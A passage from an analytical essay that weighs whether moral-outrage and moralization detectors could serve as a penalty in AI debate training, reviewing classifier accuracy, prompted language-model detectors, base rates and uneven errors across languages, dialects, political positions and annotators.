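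The classifier measures something more specific than negativity. A separate classifier for negative sentiment agreed with it on only 29% of the tweets. A developer who used an ordinary sentiment tool to penalize outrage would mostly penalize other things, such as sad or worried speeches and, in the city's debate, almost any honest description of a flood.

Brady and colleagues warn that the classifier may not work well on other platforms or topics, and they say researchers should validate it on any new kind of text. Debate speeches are very different from its training data. One tweet that it correctly flagged calls a senator a "DISGRACE" and tells her to shut her "lying mouth," and a language model arguing about a flood wall is unlikely to write like that. They also think its estimates of how outrage changes over time may be more accurate than any single estimate. A developer could therefore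 use it to monitor whether debaters express more outrage during training, but a penalty requires scoring each speech individually.

The labels record the outrage that onlookers saw in a post, which may differ from what the poster felt. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they posted and found that readers tended to overestimate it. This is a serious problem for research on people's feelings, but it matters less for a penalty, since a speech affects the judge through the outrage the judge perceives.

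### What 75 percent means

Accuracy is the share of all texts that a classifier labels correctly, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how common outrage is in those texts. About 44% of the 26,000 tweets contained outrage, so a program that always answered "no outrage" would have been right about 56% of the time. The classifier's 75% accuracy is about 19 points higher.

Precision and recall say more about the kinds of mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really contain outrage. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of outraged texts that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two into their harmonic mean:

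F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The program that labels every tweet "no outrage" finds none of the outraged tweets, so its recall and F1 are zero despite its 56% accuracy.

If the Digital Outrage Classifier's F1 score is for tweets that express outrage, then its F1, its accuracy and the 44% share of such tweets imply a precision of about 72% and a recall of about 70%. At those rates, it would miss about three in ten tweets that express outrage and wrongly flag about one in five of the others.

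This distinction is sometimes unclear in published figures. *Studying Moral-based Differences in the Framing of Political Tweets* (Reiter-Haas, Kopeinik and Lex, 2021) used version 2.0 of the Moral Foundations Dictionary to train a classifier and reported a recall of 0.889 for loyalty. But recall and accuracy are identical for every foundation in its results, which is what happens when researchers average recall over both classes of text. A developer would need the recall for outraged speeches alone.

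### Newer classifiers

The Digital Outrage Classifier uses a recurrent network, which is now an old design. Researchers have since trained classifiers on more capable language models, but the published results don't suggest that errors have become rare. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) includes a classifier for moralization, a broader target than outrage. On 2,682 Reddit comments, about half of them moralized, it had an accuracy of 75.5%, a precision of 73.3% and a recall of 78.8%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28% of the comments that did not moralize. The two tools can't be ranked against each other because their targets and test texts differ too much.

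Performance can also fall sharply on unfamiliar text. CHARM, a detector of moral foundations from *Less Is Moral* (2026), had an F1 of 0.72 on tweets and on Reddit comments, but only 0.54 on arguments and 0.57 on average across nine collections. After its developers retrained it without the Reddit comments, its F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.38 on Reddit and from 0.54 to 0.37 on arguments. A tool's accuracy on tweets is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on debates, though a developer could probably reduce this problem by adding a few thousand labeled debate speeches to the training data.

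Detectors also often disagree with each other. *FUBU-EPSTEIN* (2026) is a collection of tweets about the Jeffrey Epstein case, with about 12 million labeled entries. A general language model following written instructions and a classifier trained for the task each sorted the entries by moral emotion, with one category for condemning others. They chose the same category for 47.7% of the entries, or 59.3% after the researchers merged two similar categories. If each entry has one correct label, at least one model was wrong whenever they disagreed, so even after the merger, one of them must have been wrong on at least 20% of the entries.

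A classifier might also learn to recognize topics that make people angry instead of anger. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) describes classifiers for moral emotions in Korean and American news videos on YouTube. The topics with the highest scores for condemning others included Donald Trump's hush money trial and a murder case in South Korea. The researchers took this as evidence that the classifiers worked, because people condemn these topics. But a classifier that had only learned which topics provoke condemnation would also give them high scores. A penalty based on that classifier would apply to a debater who mentioned a child's death, however calmly.

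A developer could test for this by scoring calm and outraged speeches on the same topic. The city's three speeches are a small example. If a classifier gave Speech A a high score because the speech mentions newborns and deaths, it would be responding to the topic.

### When outrage is rare

The language the classifiers were built to detect was common in every collection where its share is known. Outrage could be much rarer in debates, and a classifier's flags would then be wrong far more often.

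Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of debate speeches contain outrage, and that a detector flags 75% of those speeches (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 75% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Out of 2,000 speeches, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| No outrage | 475 | 1,425 | 1,900 |
| Total | 550 | 1,450 | 2,000 |

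Only 75 of the 550 flagged speeches, or about 14%, contain outrage. The detector's accuracy is still 75%, but its F1 is 0.23. If 44% of the speeches contained outrage, as in the Digital Outrage Classifier's training data, about 70% of the speeches the detector flagged would contain it. For half of the flags to be right when 5% of speeches contain outrage, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 4% of the speeches without outrage, instead of 25%.

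A detector that is usually wrong when it flags a speech could still be useful for training. In this example, it flags outraged speeches three times as often as others, so over many debates a debater would lose more reward by being outraged than by staying calm. This works only if the mistakes are roughly random. If the detector consistently flags one kind of legitimate speech, such as speeches that mention deaths, the debater will learn to avoid that too.

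The flags would become even less reliable if the penalty worked. If it reduced outrage from 5% to 1% of speeches and the detector stayed the same, only 15 of every 510 flagged speeches would contain outrage, so about 97% of the penalties would fall on speeches without any.

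## Can language models detect moralizing that uses no outraged words?

Neither a list of moral-emotional words nor a perfect classifier of outrage would flag Speech C, the calm refusal to compare. A developer can instead describe moralizing to a general language model and ask whether a speech fits the description. In a test on German texts, the best detector of this kind was right about 80% of the time. But all of those texts contained at least one word associated with morality, so the result is weak evidence of how well such detectors catch moralizing in completely neutral words.

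### How a prompted detector works

A prompted detector is an ordinary language model that receives instructions along with each text and needs no further training. The instructions that Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) wrote for *The Moralization Corpus* have three main parts.

1. **A definition.** A text moralizes if it contains a moral value, a demand, and an argument that links the two. The demand can be explicit or implied.
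2. **Steps.** The model first lists the moral values in the text. It then copies out the demand, or puts it into words if the text only implies it, and checks whether the values support it.
3. **A verdict.** The model answers yes or no in a fixed format that a program can read, with a short explanation.

Speech C meets the definition because it uses a moral value, the city's duty to newborns, to justify an implicit demand to pay for the neonatal unit before considering anything else. A word list can't distinguish this use of "duty" from the one in "the nurses on duty that night."

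Speech A arguably meets the definition too, because it appeals to the value of saving lives and implies that the city should build the unit. One of Becker and colleagues' examples of moralization is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals," which is an ordinary moral argument that an opponent can answer. They study moralization without treating it as good or bad, so their definition doesn't need to separate Speech A from Speech C, but a definition used to penalize speeches does.

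A developer could prompt a model with a narrower definition of moralizing, such as whether a debater tells the judge not to compare the options. The main advantage of a prompted detector is that its target can be changed by rewriting the prompt, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels. But nobody seems to have tested a detector of unthinkability framing, and the results below are for broader targets.

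### The Moralization Corpus

Becker and colleagues, linguists at Heidelberg University, collected 11,503 short German passages from parliamentary debates, newspaper commentaries, letters to the editor, interviews, court reports, Wikipedia discussions and non-fiction books. They searched for passages containing any of about 3,000 words that can signal morality, such as "freedom" and "guilt," so the collection excludes passages that moralize without these words.

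Two people with a background in linguistics read each passage and decided whether it moralized. Their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. This is high for a judgment of this kind, but two readers who agree can both overlook the same moralizing. Three experts rechecked the passages marked as not moralizing in the 1,584-passage test set and added 278 moralizations. About 45% of the test set then counted as moralizing, compared with 18% of the passages that nobody had rechecked.

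In the moralizing passages, 47% of the demands were implicit. One passage implies a demand for equal pay by pointing out that women still earn less than men although Germany's constitution guarantees equality. Speakers in parliament were more direct and made 66% of their demands explicitly.

Becker and colleagues then tested five language models with seven prompts each. The basic prompt gave minimal instructions. The other six described the task in detail, and some of them included ten worked examples or asked the model to explain its reasoning. The scores below are macro F1, which here is the average of the F1 for moralizing passages and the F1 for all others.

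| Model | Basic prompt | Best detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Command A (Cohere) | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A detailed definition helped every model. With the basic prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have flagged nearly everything. Worked examples helped less consistently. Adding ten of them to the same step-by-step instructions raised Llama's score from 0.69 to 0.75 but lowered Mistral's from 0.68 to 0.62. A majority vote of all five models scored 0.76 at best, slightly below Command A alone.

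Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, also found that written guidance helps models detect 19 values, such as security and tradition, in single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Adding relevant definitions and guidelines to the input improved every kind of model they tested. Larger models did not always do better, and giving prompted models the whole document did not consistently help.

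Command A's best result implies that it found about four in five of the moralizing passages and wrongly flagged about one in five of the others. If 36% of debate speeches moralized, as in the corpus's parliamentary passages, about 69% of its flags would be correct. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers may have scored the models against the labels from before the recheck. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 31% of the tested passages counted as moralizing, compared with 45% after the recheck. If the researchers did use the earlier labels, some "false alarms" were passages that the experts later decided were moralizing.

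### False alarms and misses

To compare models with people, Becker and colleagues chose 150 passages and gave five people the same detailed instructions as the models. Two were student assistants who had worked on the project for a few months, and three were experts with at least a year's experience.

| Who judged | Share of the 150 passages called moralizing |
|---|---|
| Student assistants | 23–24% |
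| Experts (average) | 38% |
| The corpus's own labels | 49% |
| Language models | 59% |

The models flagged more than any group of people did, 10 points more than the corpus's labels and about 35 points more than the students. Becker and colleagues think the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than their definition and that people learn the broader definition with practice. The judge in an AI debate would probably be closer to the students, so a penalty based on the researchers' definition would apply to many speeches that the judge would not consider moralizing.

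The researchers also sorted the models' errors by cause, using the five people's majority vote as the right answer. Across all 35 combinations of model and prompt, they counted 729 false alarms and 85 misses, an average of about 21 false alarms and two misses per run through the 150 passages.

Many false alarms came from moral words in neutral passages. One passage, from a history book, described the politicians who started the world wars as reckless and compared the period with the plague years. In the city's debate, "The hospital neglected its duty to report two infant deaths" could cause the same mistake, although it is a factual claim that an opponent could check. The weaker models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small, made this error most often. The stronger models' false alarms were more often borderline cases. In one, a letter to a newspaper complained that courts settle too many cases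 in writing and that reading out the charges has become an "undignified ritual." The models labeled it moralizing in 33 of 35 runs, but four of the five people disagreed.

The misses were mainly demands that the model failed to notice. Of these 51 demands, 43 were implicit, and many of those 43 passages described a bad situation without asking anyone to change it. Models also overlooked irony and demands in negative form, such as a claim that nobody needs to make amends. Speech C comes close to this last type because its speaker tells the judge that a comparison is *not* called for.

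The features that help a detector are easy for a debater to change, which is a problem for a penalty. Becker and colleagues looked at passages on which at least 80% of the model runs and at least four of the five people agreed. Of the 31 passages that both groups called moralizing, 90% had five or more moral words, 81% made an explicit demand, and 71% had a modal verb such as "must" or "should." For the 36 that both groups called neutral, the figures were 25%, 0%, and 22%. A debater could use fewer moral words, avoid "must," and leave the judge to infer the demand.

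These percentages don't prove that the words caused the models' verdicts. Real moralizing tends to contain more moral words, so a model that understood each passage perfectly would show a similar pattern. The researchers' interpretation, that models rely more on surface cues than people do, is plausible, but testing it would require changing the wording while keeping the argument the same. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. It examined internal features associated with moral content in 14 models and found that the features largely followed the last word of the prompt, especially if that word was moral. However, the experiment used short artificial sentences and did not ask the models to detect anything.

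The models did describe many of the demands accurately. Two people rated the accuracy of 1,095 of the models' descriptions of demands in moralizing passages, and the average was 4.27 out of 5, with no notable difference between explicit and implicit demands. So a developer could have the detector write down the demand it found in each speech. If it wrote "Do not compare the unit with other projects," a person could check this against the speech much faster than they could check a score alone.

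Even a perfect detector of moralization would not flag every debater who refuses to weigh one option against another. "The unit gets built first, and flood defences can come out of whatever money remains" makes an explicit demand but names no moral value, so it doesn't meet the definition of moralization. A judge who already feels strongly about newborns might supply that value unprompted.

### A classifier trained on simulated debates

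The detector closest to the debate setting comes from Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*. It scores an argument from 0 to 1 on each of four strategies:

- **Causal** arguments predict or explain the consequences of an action.
- **Empirical** arguments rely on evidence, such as statistics or examples.
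- **Emotional** arguments use impassioned language to express or evoke feelings.
- **Moral** arguments appeal to right and wrong, justice, virtue, duty or the greater good.

The researchers started with 146 controversial topics, most of them political. Two AI agents argued opposing positions on each topic in eight debates. In four of these, the instructions required one of the strategies, and in the other four they prohibited one. A separate agent checked every argument and asked for up to two revisions of any that broke the rule. This produced 11,420 arguments averaging 63 words. Debates on the same topic with and without moral arguments are useful training data because a classifier can't score well on them just by recognizing topics that people moralize about.

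Five copies of GPT-4o then rated each argument for all four strategies. Each copy played an American with a different age, sex, race, education and party, to imitate the variety of human raters. Finally, the researchers trained RoBERTa, the small language model that Mformer also builds on, to predict the average ratings. This combines the two approaches, because a large model applies a written definition once and a small one learns to imitate its answers. This could matter in training, where computing a penalty means scoring a very large number of speeches, because prompting large models is costly, as *Less Is Moral* notes.

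Ji and colleagues measured how similarly the classifier and other raters ranked arguments, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Moral scores against GPT-4o's ratings of new AI-written arguments | 0.95 |
| Moral scores against people's ratings of such arguments | 0.73 |
| Scores for the other three strategies against people's ratings of such arguments | 0.61–0.64 |
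| Scores for the four strategies against people's ratings of US presidential debates | 0.57–0.62 |

The 0.95 shows only that the small model learned to copy GPT-4o. The 0.73 is better evidence that it detects what people would call a moral argument. The classifier also works well on new subjects. A version trained only on political topics had a correlation with GPT-4o's moral ratings of 0.94 on similar topics and 0.92 on non-political ones. The lower figures for presidential debates may matter less here, since AI debaters' arguments are written by AI, like those the classifier learned from. But the debaters' style could drift away from that of those arguments during training.

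The human ratings in this experiment were a fairly weak benchmark because the raters often disagreed. The 355 participants, all college-educated, rated arguments on a five-point scale after a short training session. Their average kappa was only 0.15, or 0.32 after the researchers reduced the scale to yes and no. Becker and colleagues' two readers reached 0.71, probably in part because they were linguists working from a checklist. A single GPT-4o rating of moral arguments correlated more strongly with the average human rating (0.61) than one person's rating did with the average of the others (0.39). A developer may therefore get a consistent score for each speech more easily from a model than from one hired reader.

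The larger problem for a penalty is that the classifier would probably give a high moral score both to Speech C, which rejects comparison, and to a moral argument that does not. One of the two example moral arguments given to the raters begins, "It is a duty of the state to protect its citizens," and Speech C talks about duty in almost the same way. The emotional score would not isolate outrage either, because it also covers hope, joy and sadness. One of its example arguments calls footballers' salaries "disgusting," a word that expresses moral condemnation as well as feeling.

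### Do models find too much morality or too little?

In Becker and colleagues' test, models labeled too many passages as moralizing. Two papers by the same two researchers reach different conclusions about whether models have the opposite problem of labeling too few. In both papers, models had to identify which of the five moral foundations a text expresses. This standard is easier to meet than moralization because the text doesn't have to demand anything. Both papers included Claude Sonnet 4 and used the same two collections of tweets and Reddit comments.

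*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared prompted models with a classifier trained on each collection, and concluded that the prompted models miss a great deal of moral content. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) concluded that models miss far less than people do. On average, its models missed 19% of the moral values in a text, while human annotators missed 53%. The models also had more false alarms, at 16% compared with 10%.

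The results for Claude Sonnet 4 on the tweets show how far apart the papers are.

| Moral foundation | Missed, *The Moral Gap* | Missed, *Beyond Human Judgment* | False alarms, *The Moral Gap* | False alarms, *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% | 34% | 36% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% | 8% | 19% |
| Authority | 58% | 15% | 14% | 25% |
| Sanctity | 65% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

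Most of the gap probably comes from how each paper decided on the right answer, though the prompts may also have differed. *The Moral Gap* counted a value as present if any annotator saw it. If one annotator in four saw an appeal to loyalty in a tweet, a model that agreed with the other three was scored as having missed it.

*Beyond Human Judgment* instead estimated how reliable each annotator was and used this to calculate how likely each value was to be present. The method multiplies how common the value is by the probability of each annotator's answer if the value were present. It then does the same for the case where the value is absent and compares the two products.

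As an invented example, suppose that 20% of tweets appeal to loyalty, and that each annotator notices half of these appeals and wrongly sees one in 10% of the other tweets. If one annotator in four says yes, the products are

Present: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0125

Absent: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0583

The probability that the tweet appeals to loyalty is 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0583), or about 18%. *The Moral Gap* would count this tweet as an appeal to loyalty, while the second method treats the lone "yes" as a probable mistake. If two of the four answers are "yes", the probability rises to about 66%.

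The second method also has a weakness: it treated the language model as one more annotator, so the model's answers helped determine what counted as right. Suppose a model finds 80% of the appeals and wrongly flags 16% of other tweets. If it also flags the tweet with one human "yes," the probability that the tweet contains an appeal rises from 18% to about 52%. Human annotators influence the right answer in the same way, so this doesn't necessarily favor models over people. But the models' 19% miss rate is probably lower than an independent check would find. The effect should be strongest in a third collection of texts, taken from news, which has only about 1.3 human annotations per text.

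An independent expert reviewed posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the human annotators had, and sided with the models in most cases. In one post, the writer asked whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" and complained that France had done little to support earlier uprisings. No annotator marked any moral value in it, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. This shows that a prompted model can recognize a moral appeal in a text with few openly moral words, but not how often it does so, because the researchers chose posts on which the models and annotators disagreed.

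The trained classifier's lead in *The Moral Gap* also depended on testing it on text similar to its training data. On Reddit comments, a version trained on the other collection had an F1 of 0.78 for detecting any moral content, the same as Claude Sonnet 4. A developer without labeled debate speeches would also have to train a classifier on other text, and would have little reason to prefer it to a language model on accuracy alone.

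Prompting a model to find more moral content can also produce many more false positives. When Skórski and Landowska used a prompt that encouraged this, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 7% of the Reddit comments with moral content instead of 18%, but it wrongly flagged 63% of the comments without any, up from 37%. In debate training, a detector like that would penalize most speeches, whether or not they moralized.

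Models look less impressive when the question is only whether a text has any moral content. *Beyond Human Judgment* measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of moral texts that a rater flags and the share of other texts that it leaves unflagged. On the tweets, the three models scored 68% to 77%, and the average annotator scored 72%. On the Reddit comments, the models scored 62% to 74%, and the average annotator scored 75%. The paper's finding that models typically rank among the top quarter of annotators comes mostly from questions about specific moral foundations and from the news texts.

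A prompted detector can also fail to return a score. In additional experiments for *Beyond Human Judgment*, the content filter on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the tweets because of their language. The most heated speeches in a debate would be the most likely to trigger such a filter, so a developer would have to decide how to penalize speeches that get no score.

Published tests of prompted detectors seem to include no models newer than 2025. Even Yeste and Rosso's May 2026 paper tested older models. Newer models may be better at recognizing implicit demands, which caused most of the misses in the German passages. But readers would still disagree, so a developer would still have to decide whether a speech should lose reward when one reader in four finds it moralizing, or only when most do.

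## Whose legitimate arguments would the penalty hit?

A debater can lose reward for a legitimate argument because the detector misclassifies its language. It can also lose reward when the classification is correct, because some arguments need moral words and some may even deserve an angry tone. More accurate detectors would help only with the misclassifications.

Misreadings do the most damage if they fall mainly on particular languages, dialects, political positions or moral outlooks. No published test seems to compare how often a moral outrage detector wrongly flags text from different groups. The available evidence comes from partial tests on moral language and more thorough tests on toxicity, a related but different target.

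### Languages and cultures

A developer who runs debates in several languages needs scores that mean the same thing in each, and word lists don't provide them. In *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2021) compared about a million English tweets with 750,000 Japanese ones, all containing a word such as "moral" or "immoral" or its Japanese equivalent. For English they used the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, which has 324 entries if each word stem counts once. The Japanese version, which two of them had helped build from the English one, has 718.

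Moral-foundation words from the English list appeared in 36% of the English tweets, and words from the Japanese list appeared in 43% of the Japanese tweets. Among the tweets with such words, the Japanese ones scored higher for fairness, loyalty and purity, and the English ones for care and authority. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a cultural difference. They may be right, but nobody labeled the tweets by hand, so the longer list might just match more tweets.

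Chinese lists differ from English ones even more. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* used a list of 1,957 moral-emotional words, about twelve times as many as the 159 on Brady and colleagues' English list, to study posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. It also counted these words per 100 characters rather than per word of text, so a score of 2 in Chinese is hardly comparable to a score of 2 in English.

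The effect of these words on sharing also depended on the topic. One more such word per 100 characters was associated with 34% more reposts when the topic was the conduct of police and other front-line officials, but 16% fewer when it was gender-based violence. If persuasion varies in a similar way, a fixed penalty would deduct the same amount for words that help debaters on one topic and hurt them on another.

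Language models avoid the problem of mismatched lists, but their accuracy still differs between languages. For *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 tweets in four languages, about half of them hate speech, and had native speakers label the moral values in each. They then tested how well Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini identified those values, using three prompts per model.

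| Language | Tweets | Average F1 | Lowest and highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 621 | 0.38 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Persian | 608 | 0.28 | 0.18–0.35 |
| Portuguese | 1,067 | 0.28 | 0.23–0.32 |
| English | 704 | 0.27 | 0.20–0.32 |

Trager and colleagues attribute the low scores in Persian and Portuguese to the small share of these languages in the models' training data. That can't fully explain the low scores, because English did no better. The tweets came from different sources in each language, and every language except Portuguese had a single annotator. Italian might therefore have scored highest because its tweets were easier, or because its annotator happened to label them the way the models did.

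Models do perform better in English when they have to make moral judgments themselves. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 open-weight models moral dilemmas in six languages and compared their answers with the majority view of native speakers. The average F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) also found that models' answers to a moral questionnaire changed with its language. Recognizing moral language doesn't require agreeing with it, so these results have little bearing on an ordinary detector. They would matter a great deal if a developer asked the detector to excuse outrage that the facts justify, because it would then have to make moral judgments about those facts.

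Translating labeled English posts could provide training data for other languages. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 such posts into Polish for about $200, then trained the same simple classifier on each version. The classifier ranked posts almost as well in Polish. Across 50 combinations of topic and moral foundation, the median gap in AUC was 0.018, and the largest was 0.047, for appeals to authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter."

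However, the labels came from people who had read the English originals. Nobody asked Polish speakers whether they found the same posts moral, so the result shows only that translation preserves what the original readers noticed. Translation can also make wording harsher, as in one Reddit post where the neutral "sleeping with her" became a cruder expression in Polish. If a developer translated speeches before scoring them, a debater could lose reward for a word the translator chose.

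### Dialect

The best-known evidence of uneven errors comes from toxicity detectors, which look for insults, threats and hate speech. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used toxicity datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American. The human labels were part of the cause. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was in this dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also reported racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

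Researchers have since found ways to reduce the bias, but it persists. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) added a second classifier trained specifically on African American English, which reduced the bias substantially with little loss of overall performance. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) still found bias in most of the tools it tested, which included Google's Perspective. In one example, Perspective rated the same complaint, that the police murder Black people, as more toxic when it used an African American English expression than when it said "African-Americans." More recently, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audited language models for dialect bias.

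Reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, have a related weakness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of answers in which one answer was either judged better by people or constructed to be better. They then used automatic rules to convert the texts into African American Language. After the conversion, every model picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

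All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions than to the converted ones, but this result did not hold for sentences people had written. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. Speakers of the dialect had rated text from part of the conversion process only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so awkward sentences may explain some of the converted versions' lower scores.

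It is unclear whether detectors of moral language share this bias. Skórski's classifier was barely better than guessing on one collection of hate speech tweets in which African American English is common. Its AUC there was between 0.51 and 0.60 in English, compared with typical values of 0.75 to 0.89 on other Twitter topics. But Skórski attributes this to a shortage of moral content in those tweets, and the classifier did much better on another collection with many dialect features.

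The direct effect on AI debaters would probably be small, since language models write standard English unless asked for something else. The risk arises when they quote people. A debater arguing for the neonatal unit might quote a mother describing what happened when the nearest ward was full. If her dialect raises the detector's score, training would teach the debater to paraphrase her, and the judge would get the debater's version of her testimony instead of her own words.

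### Political positions

Political groups differ in how much moral language they use. In *EMONA* (2024), a collection of news articles annotated for moral opinions about events, outlets on the left and right present more events in moral terms than centrist outlets do, and more of their moral judgments are negative. *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News* (2020) found that liberal outlets put more emphasis on impurity and rebellion, while conservative outlets put more on cruelty and suffering.

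These differences are in what journalists wrote, so even a flawless detector of negative moral language would give higher scores to positions on the left and right than to centrist ones. A debater who wants to abolish a program because it is unjust would be penalized more than one who wants to adjust its budget by 3%. A developer who adopts such a penalty should at least know that it favors moderate positions, even if some people might welcome that.

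The limited evidence on actual errors is mildly reassuring. Liberal and conservative raters largely agreed about outrage when they labeled the tweets for the Digital Outrage Classifier. That makes a strong partisan bias in its labels less likely, at least for American controversies of that period. The trained classifier could still be biased, because it might have learned to associate outrage with the names and slogans that one side used more.

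### The people who labeled the examples

A detector trained on human labels also inherits the annotators' leanings. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) measured how much these leanings matter, using 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labeled for moral foundations, with three to eight annotators per tweet. Ren and colleagues tried to predict each annotator's labels, whereas most developers combine labels by majority vote and treat the result as the truth.

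They started with BERT, a small language model, and trained it to produce three scores for each tweet and foundation, one for virtue, one for vice, and one for neither. They then added adjustments for each annotator. In the simpler version, each annotator had three numbers, which the model added to the three scores. An annotator who is quick to see wrongdoing would have a positive number for vice. In the more flexible version, the model learned separately how each annotator responded to 256 features of the text.

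Average macro F1 was 0.63 without adjustment, 0.67 with the simple adjustment, and 0.73 with the flexible one. The gains were largest for purity and authority.

| Moral foundation | Same prediction for all annotators | Flexible adjustment for each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Authority | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Fairness | 0.70 | 0.75 |

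Much of the annotators' disagreement was systematic, because knowing who labeled a tweet would not have helped if they had disagreed only through carelessness. Some of it came from how readily each person applied a label, since the simple adjustment worked about equally well when Ren and colleagues calculated it directly from each annotator's label frequencies. But the annotators' leanings also depended on the subject. Two annotators who had seen similar tweets both tended to find violations of care, yet for fairness one favored "neither" and the other tended to avoid it.

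This is a particular problem for arguments about authority and purity. One annotator might label "The mayor is defying a court order" a moral appeal and another a plain fact, so a debater's reward would depend on which of them the developer had hired. Research on moral foundations associates these two concerns with conservatives and religious people more than with others. Debaters defending such people's positions could therefore face the least predictable penalties, although this evidence doesn't show whether they would be penalized too much or too little. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics, so they could not test whether conservatives and liberals had labeled differently.

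### How uneven errors handicap one side

A debater with an assigned side can't avoid a position that needs words the detector flags. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth 0, and the penalty deducts 0.2 points for each flagged speech. If the detector flags 40% of one side's speeches and 10% of the other's, the average deductions per speech are 0.08 and 0.02 points. With one speech each and equally convincing cases, the first side averages 0.06 points less than the second.

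That gap does little harm by itself, because the debaters are usually copies of one model that argues each side about equally often, and the model learns nothing from a deduction it can't avoid. Deductions do harm when a debater can avoid them by dropping a good argument.

If a win earns 1 point and a flag deducts 0.2, an argument that raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and its chance of a flag by 30 gains 0.05 points on average but loses 0.06. Training therefore favors leaving it out. An opponent with an equally strong argument in words that the detector ignores keeps that argument and the full 0.05 points. After enough training, the judge hears all of one side's arguments but only some of the other's.

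The judge can't correct for this without knowing what is missing. Someone comparing verdicts before and after the penalty might conclude that the first side had been winning on emotion, when it had actually lost some of its evidence. If debaters chose their own answers, as in Irving and colleagues' original design, they would have a reason to pick whichever answer was easier to defend under the penalty.

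### When the moral word is the argument

Better detectors would reduce all of these problems, but not the one that arises in a debate about whether a prison may keep a man alone in his cell for ten years. The United States Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments," so a debater who argues that the practice is unconstitutional has to argue that it is cruel. The debater could say instead that ten years alone causes severe psychological harm and achieves nothing that a shorter period would not. These are good grounds for calling the punishment cruel, but they leave out the conclusion that the judge has to decide on.

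Philosophers call words like "cruel" thick terms because they describe and evaluate at the same time. "Unjust" describes less, but removing it can also remove the argument. A debater might say, "It is unjust that the poorest district pays for a wall that protects the richest." Without the moral claim, the sentence only states who pays for whose protection, and the other side can accept that without answering the objection.

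Moral terms sometimes let debaters skip the reasoning, but the test is whether the opponent has something to answer. In the prison debate, the opponent can dispute the harm, argue that the isolation protects guards, or propose a different standard of cruelty. The debater in Speech B says that its opponents disgust it, which gives them nothing comparable to dispute.

The number of legitimate arguments the penalty hits therefore depends on what the detector is meant to find. A perfect detector of moralization, as Becker and colleagues define it, would flag a calm argument that solitary confinement is cruel, while a perfect detector of moral outrage would not. Broadening the target to catch speeches like C puts more ordinary moral arguments at risk of being penalized.

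### Can outrage itself be legitimate?

So far, this section has treated the moral claim as the legitimate part of a speech. A defender of the penalty could exempt moral claims and still penalize anger. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), gives a reason to doubt this approach. People often tell victims of injustice not to be angry because anger will only make things worse for them. She points out that even when this advice is correct, the anger may still be apt, meaning that it responds to a real moral violation and is in proportion to it.

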